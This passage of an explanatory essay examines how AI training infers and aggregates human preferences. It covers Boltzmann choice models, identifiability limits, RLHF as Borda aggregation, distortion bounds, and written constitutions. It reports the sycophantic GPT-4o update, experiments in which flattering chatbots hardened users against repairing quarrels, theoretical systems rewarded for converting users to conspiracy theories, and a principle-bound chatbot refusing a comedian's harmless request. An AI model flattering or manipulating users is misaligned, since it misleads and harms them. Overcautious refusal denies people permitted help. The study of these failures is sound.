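Every formula in the table except maximin stops protecting the minority if it is small enough. The council could choose a steeper formula to protect a smaller group, but it would also have to use that formula for hospitals, roads and schools, where it might mean giving up large benefits to many people for a small benefit to somebody worse off.

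A priority rule can also override a person's wishes when nobody else is affected. Suppose Carla's utility will stay at 12 without a treatment, while the treatment would give her an equal chance of 25 or 1. She wants the treatment because her expected utility with it is 13. But a council that adds the square roots of final utilities would refuse, because the average square root is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 with the treatment and about 3.46 without it. The council could instead take the square root of her expected utility, but society's preferences would then break the expected-utility axioms that Harsanyi thought they should satisfy. If her utilities already measure how much she wants each outcome, her preferences give the council no reason to take square roots.

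Maximin has bigger drawbacks. If all 1,000 residents start at 10, the council can't adopt longer opening hours that would add 5 to 999 people and take 0.01 from the last one. And when a policy helps others but leaves the worst-off person where she was, maximin ranks it equal to doing nothing. This violates a principle that Adler takes from Broome, that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. The usual fix is to compare the second-worst-off when the worst-off are tied, and so on up, but this still rules out the longer opening hours.

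These rules also require comparing people's levels of preference satisfaction, which the sum doesn't. The council has to know who is worse off, and to add square roots it also needs a meaningful zero. If everyone starts at 100 instead of 10, with the same gains and losses, adding square roots gives a gain of about 45 and a loss of about 41, so the ban on the 100 would pass. The council can't use the standard gamble to find the right starting point, because the gamble's zero is arbitrary. Rawls avoided comparing levels of preference satisfaction by judging people's positions by their share of things like income and liberties, but a preference utilitarian who did that would no longer be going by what people prefer.

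Even with the right levels, these rules protect people only for being badly off, so they may not protect a hated minority that is prosperous. Suppose the 100 start at 30 and the 900 at 10, and the ban lowers the 100 to 22 and raises the 900 to 11. Adding square roots now gives a gain of about 139 and a loss of about 79, so the ban passes. Maximin favours it too, because the lowest utility rises from 10 to 11. A single very badly off supporter could also lead maximin to favour the ban. If he starts at 1 and everyone else at 10, and the ban raises him to 2 while lowering each of the 100 to 2, the lowest utility still rises.

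## Inferring what one person wants in AI systems

Before the council can combine people's utilities under any rule, somebody has to find out what those utilities are. Developers of AI systems have partly automated this step. Suppose Ana uses an AI assistant to write letters. To write letters she will like, the assistant has to estimate her preferences. It can do this from her choices, such as which drafts she sends, or from her answers, such as how she rates them. It doesn't have to compare her preferences with Ben's, so its task is simpler than the council's. But an assistant that she talks to every day can also change what she wants.

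### From choices to scores

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the system needs a model of choice that allows for mistakes. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, takes its name from a formula in physics. It makes the chance that a person chooses option *c* proportional to the exponential of the option's expected utility:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *u*(*c*)).

The number *β* represents how reliably she chooses. If *β* is 0, she picks at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always picking the option with the highest utility. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

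*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Suppose the system offers Ana a short and a long draft of each of ten letters, and she picks the short one eight times. With *β* set at 1, the system estimates the gap in utility between short and long drafts by finding the value that makes her choices most likely. If the gap were 0, she would pick the short draft half the time, and her exact sequence of choices would have a probability of about 0.001. If it were 3, she would pick the short draft 95% of the time, so her two choices of a long draft would be unlikely, and the sequence would have a probability of about 0.0015. The best fit is a gap of about 1.39, at which she picks the short draft 80% of the time and the sequence has a probability of about 0.0067.

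The system can also predict choices Ana has never made. If she prefers long drafts to drafts in verse by another 1.39, the gap between short drafts and verse is 2.77, and she should pick the short draft 94% of the time. Chatbot developers do this on a large scale by training a reward model on many comparisons, so it can score replies nobody has compared. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

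The scores measure strength of preference only relative to the assumed value of *β*. If *β* were 2 instead of 1, the same ten choices would imply a gap of only 0.69. A careful person with a mild preference can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with a strong one.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, and rarer when they are more serious, but many real mistakes follow a pattern. In the American company's pension plan, for instance, membership was 86% with automatic enrolment and 49% without it. If a system treated these figures as the repeated choices of one typical employee, it would infer a gap of about 1.8 in favour of the pension with automatic enrolment and almost no preference without it.

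### What Jack wants and how he errs

A system could infer a person's preferences better if it also learned her typical mistakes, but it can't separate the two from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which serves as a utility function, and a planner, which turns it into actions and includes all her biases. The system observes only the actions, not the reward function or the planner that produced them.

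Harsanyi's heavy smoker, Jack, had decided to quit but kept smoking. Suppose a system could predict exactly what Jack would do in every situation. All of these explanations would fit:

| What Jack wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever he is doing at each moment | He always does what he most wants |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits |
| The opposite of whatever he is doing | He always does what he least wants |
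| To quit smoking, among other things | Sensibly, except when a craving or some other weakness gets the better of him |

Any set of preferences will fit Jack's behaviour, because we can imagine a planner that ignores those preferences and produces the same behaviour. Watching him for longer won't help, since the system can already predict everything he does. Asking him won't help either, because saying "I want to quit" is one more action that each explanation already predicts.

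When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Jack's behaviour. The first three in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth, which is the only sensible one, also has to specify when his cravings overcome him and by how much, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

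They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, based on how much detail an account of human biases needs and how often people disagree about what is rational. Another part of their result doesn't depend on this claim. If we reverse all of Jack's preferences in the fourth explanation and also reverse how he acts on them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives the system almost no reason to conclude that Jack wants to quit rather than the reverse.

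Economists would call this an identification problem, a question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes identification as the defining challenge for economists who work with observational data. He writes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally worried more about computing power, because they could simulate as much data as they liked. But simulated data don't help us find out what Jack wants.

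Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. The two hope a few such assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Decisions people reach after long thought would then count for more, so Jack's decision to quit would outweigh a cigarette he lights without thinking.

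We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but he has been betting as if his were even stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her action fits both aims, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. To check this in a human, we would need to know what the patterns in her brain stood for.

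The system isn't neutral even with these assumptions, because giving more weight to long deliberation means somebody has decided that quick choices are more likely to be mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel's evaluator had to make the same kind of judgement when deciding which version of the pension plan to ignore.

### A popular update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

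OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a candid reply scores 5 on the main signal and 1 on clicks, while a flattering reply scores 3 and 4. If clicks count half as much as the main signal, the candid reply wins by 5.5 to 5, but if they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.

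The checks before release also relied heavily on what users liked. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

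A thumbs-up records that Ana liked a reply when she read it. If the reply praised an angry letter, and she wishes the next day that she hadn't sent it, the click still counts in favour of praising angry letters. A preference utilitarian who follows Harsanyi would use her judgement from the next day. The OpenAI episode is only suggestive evidence that clicks and later judgements differ in this way, because OpenAI published no figures, called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. OpenAI also didn't report whether users had second thoughts about replies they had liked.

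### Advice about real quarrels

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what flattering advice does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o, and later ones may behave differently.

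They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or criticised it. In the third, each participant recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had set up the model either to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do, or not to endorse them. The table shows how results for people who got the sycophantic version differed from the others.

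| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% better. In the live chat, they had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity, and said they would be more likely to use it again. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't detectably weaken its effect on their judgement.

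Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Someone who approves of advice that left out the other side hasn't judged it with all the relevant facts in mind, so a high rating may not show an informed preference. But the experiments didn't ask participants to rate the advice again after hearing the other side, so we don't know how many would have changed their ratings.

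The researchers also had no neutral version to compare with, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, and some participants may have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong.

### Systems that change what people want

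These participants' judgements shifted after a single conversation. A system that learns from someone for months could change the preferences it is learning. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the simple case of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training objectives can reward a system for changing what a person wants. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them at first and would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who would score each later one at 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If each round is scored by the preferences he has at the time, showing him conspiracy theories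 for ten rounds scores −100 + (9 × 100) = 800. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him. By his original preferences, the same ten rounds would score −1,000.

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time use nearly this objective. Making the system plan only one round ahead would protect Bob, because converting him would then lose 100 and gain nothing. But they found that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

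Going by a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and might prevent him from changing his mind. A therapy chatbot trained this way could encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that a client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that account for changing preferences and found that each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

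The scores alone can't show which kinds of influence are acceptable. Suppose the system played opera to Bob, who hated it until he had heard some and then loved it. The scores could be the same, yet many people would think the system had done him a favour. Lena's choice between the fishing village and surgery raised the same difficulty, but here the system helps decide which version of the person will exist.

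These theoretical examples don't show that any system in use has learned to change people's preferences to get higher scores. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

A system could also serve someone's preferences without changing them, by taking decisions away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control from him. If it knew that Jack wanted to quit smoking, it might lock up his cigarettes. As with the tenant whose housing officer picked her flat, preference utilitarianism would count this as a loss only if Jack also cared about making the decision himself.

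### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that preferences are the wrong target for developers. It argues that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, which sometimes don't produce a preference. For example, someone may be unable to say whether it is better to stay in a democratic country, where she is likely to be poor, or move to one that would give her security but no political freedom. A system that gives each option a utility will rank them anyway. Some people also want to harm others. Preferences change too, and when the change doesn't come from learning or better reasoning, the new ones are no more informed than the old.

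Zhi-Xuan and co-authors add that much current training doesn't really aim at satisfying preferences. People who compare replies for developers usually judge whether the replies are helpful, truthful or harmless, not which reply they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors think developers should openly aim at standards that suit a system's role, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate and agree on them.

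They suggest holding a general assistant to the standard of a good human assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, doesn't manipulate their values and may refuse to harm others. Such an assistant would help Lena learn about both lives and let her choose, and it wouldn't try to convert Bob.

The best reply is that these norms still depend on preferences. What counts as helping Ana depends largely on what she wants, and the authors accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences and that maximising a score is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. If a norm has authority because people would agree to it, their agreement looks like a preference for living with assistants that follow it. A preference utilitarian could then defend the norm as Harsanyi defended rules, by arguing that people's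 preferences are best satisfied when every assistant follows it. On this view, assistants are sycophantic because developers measured the wrong preferences, and developers should try harder to find the informed ones.

Norms don't remove the measurement problem either. OpenAI already had a written standard that discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Training a system on people's judgements of good assistance may also produce flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic model gave better advice and had more integrity. But the written standard gave OpenAI a reason to call the update a mistake even though the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

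The reply works well when more information would correct a preference, as it might for someone who has heard only flattering advice about a quarrel. It works less well for Bob and Lena, because more information may not settle which of their conflicting preferences to follow. An assistant would still need a rule about how far it may influence them. A preference utilitarian could say that most people would prefer an assistant that doesn't push them either way. That may be true, but participants in the live chats were more willing to return to the model that had pushed them.

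## Combining many people's judgements in AI training

Ana's assistant only had to learn what Ana wanted, but developers usually train one system for millions of people, so they have to combine judgements from people who disagree, as the council does. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically relies on comparisons between pairs of replies.

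An annotator sees two of the system's replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer fits the reward model's scores to many such picks using the choice formula from the last section, so a bigger gap between two scores means the higher-scoring reply should be picked more often. The developer then trains the system to score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

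The formula describes one person who sometimes makes mistakes, but developers usually apply it to the pooled choices of all annotators. If 60 annotators prefer one reply and 40 prefer another, the reward model treats the disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to aggregating their preferences, whether or not the developer intended it.

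### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. All 100 compare each pair equally often and always pick the reply they prefer. We can set C's score at 0 and work out the scores for A and B that best fit these picks.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
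|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. The scores rank the replies by average win rate, and Halpern and colleagues prove that this always happens in the idealised case where the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each reply any score. If the model predicts a lower average win rate for B than the actual one, raising B's score improves the fit. So at the best fit, every reply's predicted average equals its actual average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the replies with the highest actual averages get the highest scores.

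A reply's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. When three replies are compared equally often, Borda scores rank them in the same order as the points method the council considered earlier, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The fitted scores can match every reply's average and still get a particular pair wrong. Here they predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but A wins 60% of their comparisons.

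B looks like a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. But the result depends on which other replies the annotators see. If C made up less than a fifth of the replies they compared, A would get the highest score, because B's easy wins over C would count for less. A language model can write the same answer in dozens of slightly different ways, so how often C appears may depend more on the model than on anyone's preferences. One proposed remedy gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as near-duplicates.

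Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because they use a single formula that has to work for replies nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this restriction can make a model rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

### How picks lose strength

Now suppose 60% of people prefer reply *y* to reply *z* by 2, and the other 40% prefer *z* by 4. On average, *z* is better by (0.4 × 4) − (0.6 × 2) = 0.4, so the sum favours *z*. With *β*, the number that represents how reliably people choose, set at 1, someone who prefers *y* by 2 picks it 88.1% of the time, and someone who prefers *z* by 4 picks *y* only 1.8% of the time. The share of picks that go to *y* is

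(0.6 × 0.881) + (0.4 × 0.018) ≈ 0.536,

so *y* wins 53.6% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

Pick rates can't exceed 100%, so the group that cares twice as much picks its favourite 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the other group. The picks therefore show only a little of the difference in strength. A population in which everybody prefers *y* by about 0.14 would also pick *y* 53.6% of the time. The sum favours *z* in the divided population and *y* in the nearly indifferent one, but a developer who gets one pick from each person can't tell the two populations apart, however many people she asks.

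Less careful annotators would have given a better guide to the sum. If *β* were 0.1, their picks would be close to random, but how much more often they picked one reply than the other would be almost proportional to the strength of their preferences. Reply *y* would then win only 49.0% of the comparisons, and *z* would get the higher score. If annotators never made mistakes, *y* would win exactly 60%, as in a head count.

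Training can make a system give a slightly preferred reply almost every time. The score gap between *y* and *z* is only 0.14. Suppose the original system gives each reply half the time. If the developer weights scores lightly against the penalty for changing the system, the trained system might give *y* 54% of the time. If she weights them ten times as heavily, it gives *y* 81% of the time, and at thirty times, 99%. Some developers lose the minority's view even earlier, because they ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. The reward model then gets the same data whether a reply wins narrowly or unanimously.

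### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility these methods can lose. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and divided the highest achievable average by the average that a method achieves. They called this ratio the distortion and looked for its largest possible value. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that half of the achievable average is lost.

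Their hardest cases involve a small group with a strong preference. Suppose 20% of people value reply *a* at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the other 80% value *a* at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. If *β* is 5, *a* wins about half its comparisons with each other reply, so the picks don't show that *a* has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. If the group shrinks to 19%, *a* loses more than half its comparisons with each alternative, although its average utility is still more than twice as high. The two wheelchair users who wanted a ramp were in a similar position when three of their neighbours mildly preferred a flower bed.

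When each person makes one comparison and there are many replies to choose from, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

Gölz and colleagues proved that, for training with a reward model, the ratio is at most the square of this figure, provided the developer lets the system move as far from its original behaviour as the scores suggest.

| *β* | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest ratio any method can guarantee | Upper limit with a reward model |
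|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss can be far greater if the developer makes the system stay close to its original behaviour. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular reply *c*, which the system almost never gives and can't easily learn to give, so in practice it can only choose between *a* and *b*. Suppose also that *β* is 10 and that almost everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but two people in every 10,000 value *b* at 1 and the other two replies at 0. Both *a* and *b* lose to *c* nearly every time, but this tiny minority's choices make *b* lose slightly less often. As a result, *b* gets a higher score than *a* and the system learns to give it, although almost everyone prefers *a* to *b* and *a*'s average utility is about 500 times as high.

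That example needs a big mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the system gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues examine how much this mismatch matters. They conclude that without it, training with a reward model can do nearly as well on average as the best possible system, and that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring about average utility, which a preference utilitarian wants to maximise, but it doesn't show who bears the remaining loss.

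### Training without scores

Some researchers avoid scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a system whose replies people prefer at least half the time to the replies of any rival system. It is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, because training works like a game between two systems, each trained to give the reply that people would pick over the other's. Such a system always exists if it can vary its replies. In the cycle among Ana, Farah and Gus, it would recommend the park, the library and the car park a third of the time each. When one reply beats every other, the system always gives that reply, so in the first example it would choose A.

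Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning guarantees the lowest ratio in the table, and that no method can guarantee a lower one. When *β* is 5, Nash learning guarantees people at least 39% of the best achievable average utility, compared with 16% for a reward model. The guarantee for Nash learning holds however the developer chooses the pairs and however close the system has to stay to its original behaviour, so it rules out disasters like the one with *b*.

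Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee, but it can still do worse than a reward model in some cases. Suppose the 60 annotators in the first example value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other 40 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. The reward model picks B, while Nash learning picks A because a majority prefers it. Neither method helps the 19% who badly want a reply that loses every comparison.

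### Asking twice and timing the answer

A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking each person more than once. In the divided population, where 60% prefer *y* by 2 and 40% prefer *z* by 4, someone who makes the same comparison twice will give the same answer 86% of the time. In the population where everyone prefers *y* by 0.14, the figure is 50%. The developer could easily tell the two populations apart, but only if she records which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that without such records, no estimator of a widely used type gives a reliable estimate of how much people's strengths of preference vary.

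According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover a population's whole mix of preferences, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) assume nothing about how one person's preferences relate to another's. They proved that the number of comparisons needed per person then grows as the difference in average utility between the options shrinks, though only logarithmically.

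One of their methods estimates a person's strength of preference from her number of wins for each option. With *β* at 1, if she picks *y* *w* times out of *d*, the estimate is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*w*) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − *w*)),

where a bracket counts as 0 if she never picks that option. Someone who picks *y* both times out of two gets 1.5, and someone who picks each option once gets 0. Applying the method to the divided population, we find that the average estimate still wrongly favours *y* after 11 repetitions and switches to *z* after 12.

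The method also assumes that each repetition is an independent choice. Someone who compares the same two replies 12 times will probably remember her earlier answer and repeat it, which would make her preference look stronger than it is. Developers may also struggle to get even a few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao mention the ranking site LM Arena, whose January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

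Developers could also record how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large literature in psychology and neuroscience that links the speed of a decision to the strength of the preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a decision as a process in which impressions of two options accumulate, with some random variation, until they reach a threshold in favour of one. The stronger the preference, the sooner this happens. In our example, people who prefer *z* by 4 would take about half as long to decide as people who are nearly indifferent, and people who prefer *y* by 2 would take about three-quarters as long.

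Echenique and colleagues can use these times to estimate a population's average strength of preference, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The method worked well in simulations and on data from an experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. Nobody has shown that it works for long chatbot replies, where response times may depend mostly on how long the replies take to read. Standard datasets for training language models also don't record response times yet.

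The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If Ana deliberates over every choice and Ben answers immediately, it will estimate that Ben has stronger preferences. Gölz and colleagues, as well as Aiyer and Shao, make an equivalent assumption when they use one value of *β* for everybody and put all utilities between 0 and 1. This is again the problem of comparing the strength of preferences between people, and collecting more comparisons or response times can't solve it.

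### Four sets of real preferences

The proofs show what could go wrong, but not how often real people's preferences have the patterns that cause trouble. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used people's actual choices about who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and which of two chatbot replies is better. They estimated each participant's preferences from that person's choices and calculated how people would fare under several ways of combining those preferences.

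One way to combine people's judgements is the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of their welfare. Another is ordinary training on their anonymous choices. A third, the random dictatorship, answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Under this rule, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, since exaggerating them doesn't increase anyone's chance of being chosen. A fourth maximises the sum while keeping each individual's welfare at or above a set level.

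They measured everyone's welfare against a system that picks between the two options at random. Each of the first three rules left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies worse off than random choice would. The floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's.

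In theory, the random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. That pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. In the kidney and food decisions, participants disagreed mainly about how much things mattered rather than about which way to decide. Participants disagreed about which way to decide more often in the crash dilemmas and with the chatbot replies.

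This is encouraging for developers who have only people's picks, but the evidence has limits. The researchers assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and they reduced the chatbot replies to 15 features. They also inferred strength of preference from how consistently each participant chose, which can mistake a careful participant for one with strong feelings. A dataset of ordinary comparisons may also contain few questions on which a minority has much at stake.

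### Who does the labelling

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, ordinary training on anonymous picks gives each person the same expected welfare as a system that answers each question by drawing an annotator at random and copying her choice. A group's influence therefore equals its share of the labels, even if its share of the users is different. If a minority makes up 10% of users but supplies 2% of the labels, the random-draw system copies its members' choices 2% of the time.

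Small differences in recruitment can change which reply wins. In the divided population, 40% of the annotators preferred *z*, and *y* won 53.6% of the comparisons. If the developer had recruited a group in which 45% preferred *z*, *y*'s share would have fallen to 49.3%, and *z* would have won. A developer who hires through one agency or in one country may change the mix of annotators in this way without noticing.

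Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population would fix this mistake but wouldn't protect a small minority from a hostile majority. Suppose a chatbot serves the town with the pool, and the 900 mildly enjoy jokes that insult the 100. Each of the 900 gains 1 from such a joke compared with a harmless one, and each of the 100 loses 8. If *β* is 1 and every resident labels equally often, the insulting jokes win 65.8% of the comparisons.

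The sum also favours the jokes, by 900 to 800. If each of the 100 people lost 10 instead of 8, the sum would come out against the jokes, but the jokes would still get 65.8% of the picks. They would get the same share even if each person lost 1,000, because someone who loses 8 already picks the harmless joke almost every time. Training on picks therefore protects these people even less than the sum does.

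### Filters for machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines acting for many people should give no weight to anyone's wish for others to be worse off. In his model, Ben's utility is his own well-being plus some multiple of Ana's. The multiple is positive if he cares about her and negative if he would like her to suffer. The machine replaces a negative multiple with zero and leaves the rest of his utility unchanged. Like Harsanyi, Russell would therefore count kindness and ignore malice. If the 900 enjoy the jokes only because they hurt the 100, the machine would leave that enjoyment out of the total and decide against the jokes.

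Envy has the same mathematical form as malice, because an envious person also gains when somebody else does worse. A machine that ignored every negative weight people place on others' wellbeing would ignore much of what they want when they compare their pay or houses with their neighbours'.

A more sweeping proposal, which Dworkin favoured, is to remove all preferences about other people, including kind and principled ones. A narrower version would remove only wishes for other people's suffering. It would count a wish to punish a thief to deter others or to satisfy his victim, but not a wish to see him suffer as a matter of justice. Even this line is hard to draw, since wanting to rank above one's colleagues is much the same as wanting them to rank below.

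One argument for the narrower filter is that people might agree to it. Most people care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's, so they might give up their hostile wishes if everyone else did too. This could work where everyone is the target of someone else's hostile wishes. The argument is less convincing for the 900, who are safe from the 100 and would gain nothing by giving up their own hostile wishes.

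Like the council, developers can't tell from a choice alone why someone made it. One annotator may pick the insulting joke because she despises the 100, and another because the wordplay is clever. The developer could ask for reasons, but a hostile annotator who knew about the filter could claim she liked the wordplay.

### Written principles and their authors

Developers can instead limit what the system may do, regardless of which replies people pick. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges replies against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace some human judgements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that researchers at Anthropic have promoted such approaches as a replacement for learning from human feedback, while continuing to study human feedback. OpenAI's written standard against sycophancy has a similar purpose, although the GPT-4o update showed that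 a standard doesn't ensure that training follows it.

A principle against insulting ethnic groups blocks the jokes without anyone having to know why the 900 like them. In Goodin's terms, it filters outcomes instead of inputs. It also protects the 100 no matter how few they are or how much the others enjoy the jokes, which neither the sum nor the picks can do. But the principle may block harmless replies too. For example, the chatbot might refuse to help a comedian from the minority with jokes about her own family.

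Unlike such a principle, a floor on each person's welfare protects everyone's preferences, including hostile ones. Suppose the council lets an AI system decide whether to ban the 100 from the pool, on the condition that nobody ends up worse off than if it had tossed a coin. If the system makes a ban less likely than a coin toss would, the 900 fall below the floor, and if it makes a ban more likely, the 100 do, so only a coin toss satisfies everyone's floor. When a system decides many questions at once, people can gain on some and lose on others, so more decisions can satisfy the floor, but having to share the pool still counts as a harm to a bigot.

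Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself the result of combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. In a 2024 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Saffron Huang and colleagues asked members of the public to help write a constitution. This gives more people a say, but if the town voted on a principle against insulting the 100, the 900 could reject it. A developer could exclude hostile votes on the principles, but she would need another principle to identify them, and she couldn't let the same voters choose that one.

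Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors and weights give power to whoever sets them, and they leave it to governance to decide who that should be. They add that developers already have this power, since anyone who recruits annotators decides whose preferences count and by how much. If a floor or principle is published, the 100 can at least object to it specifically, whereas they may never find out who labelled the jokes.
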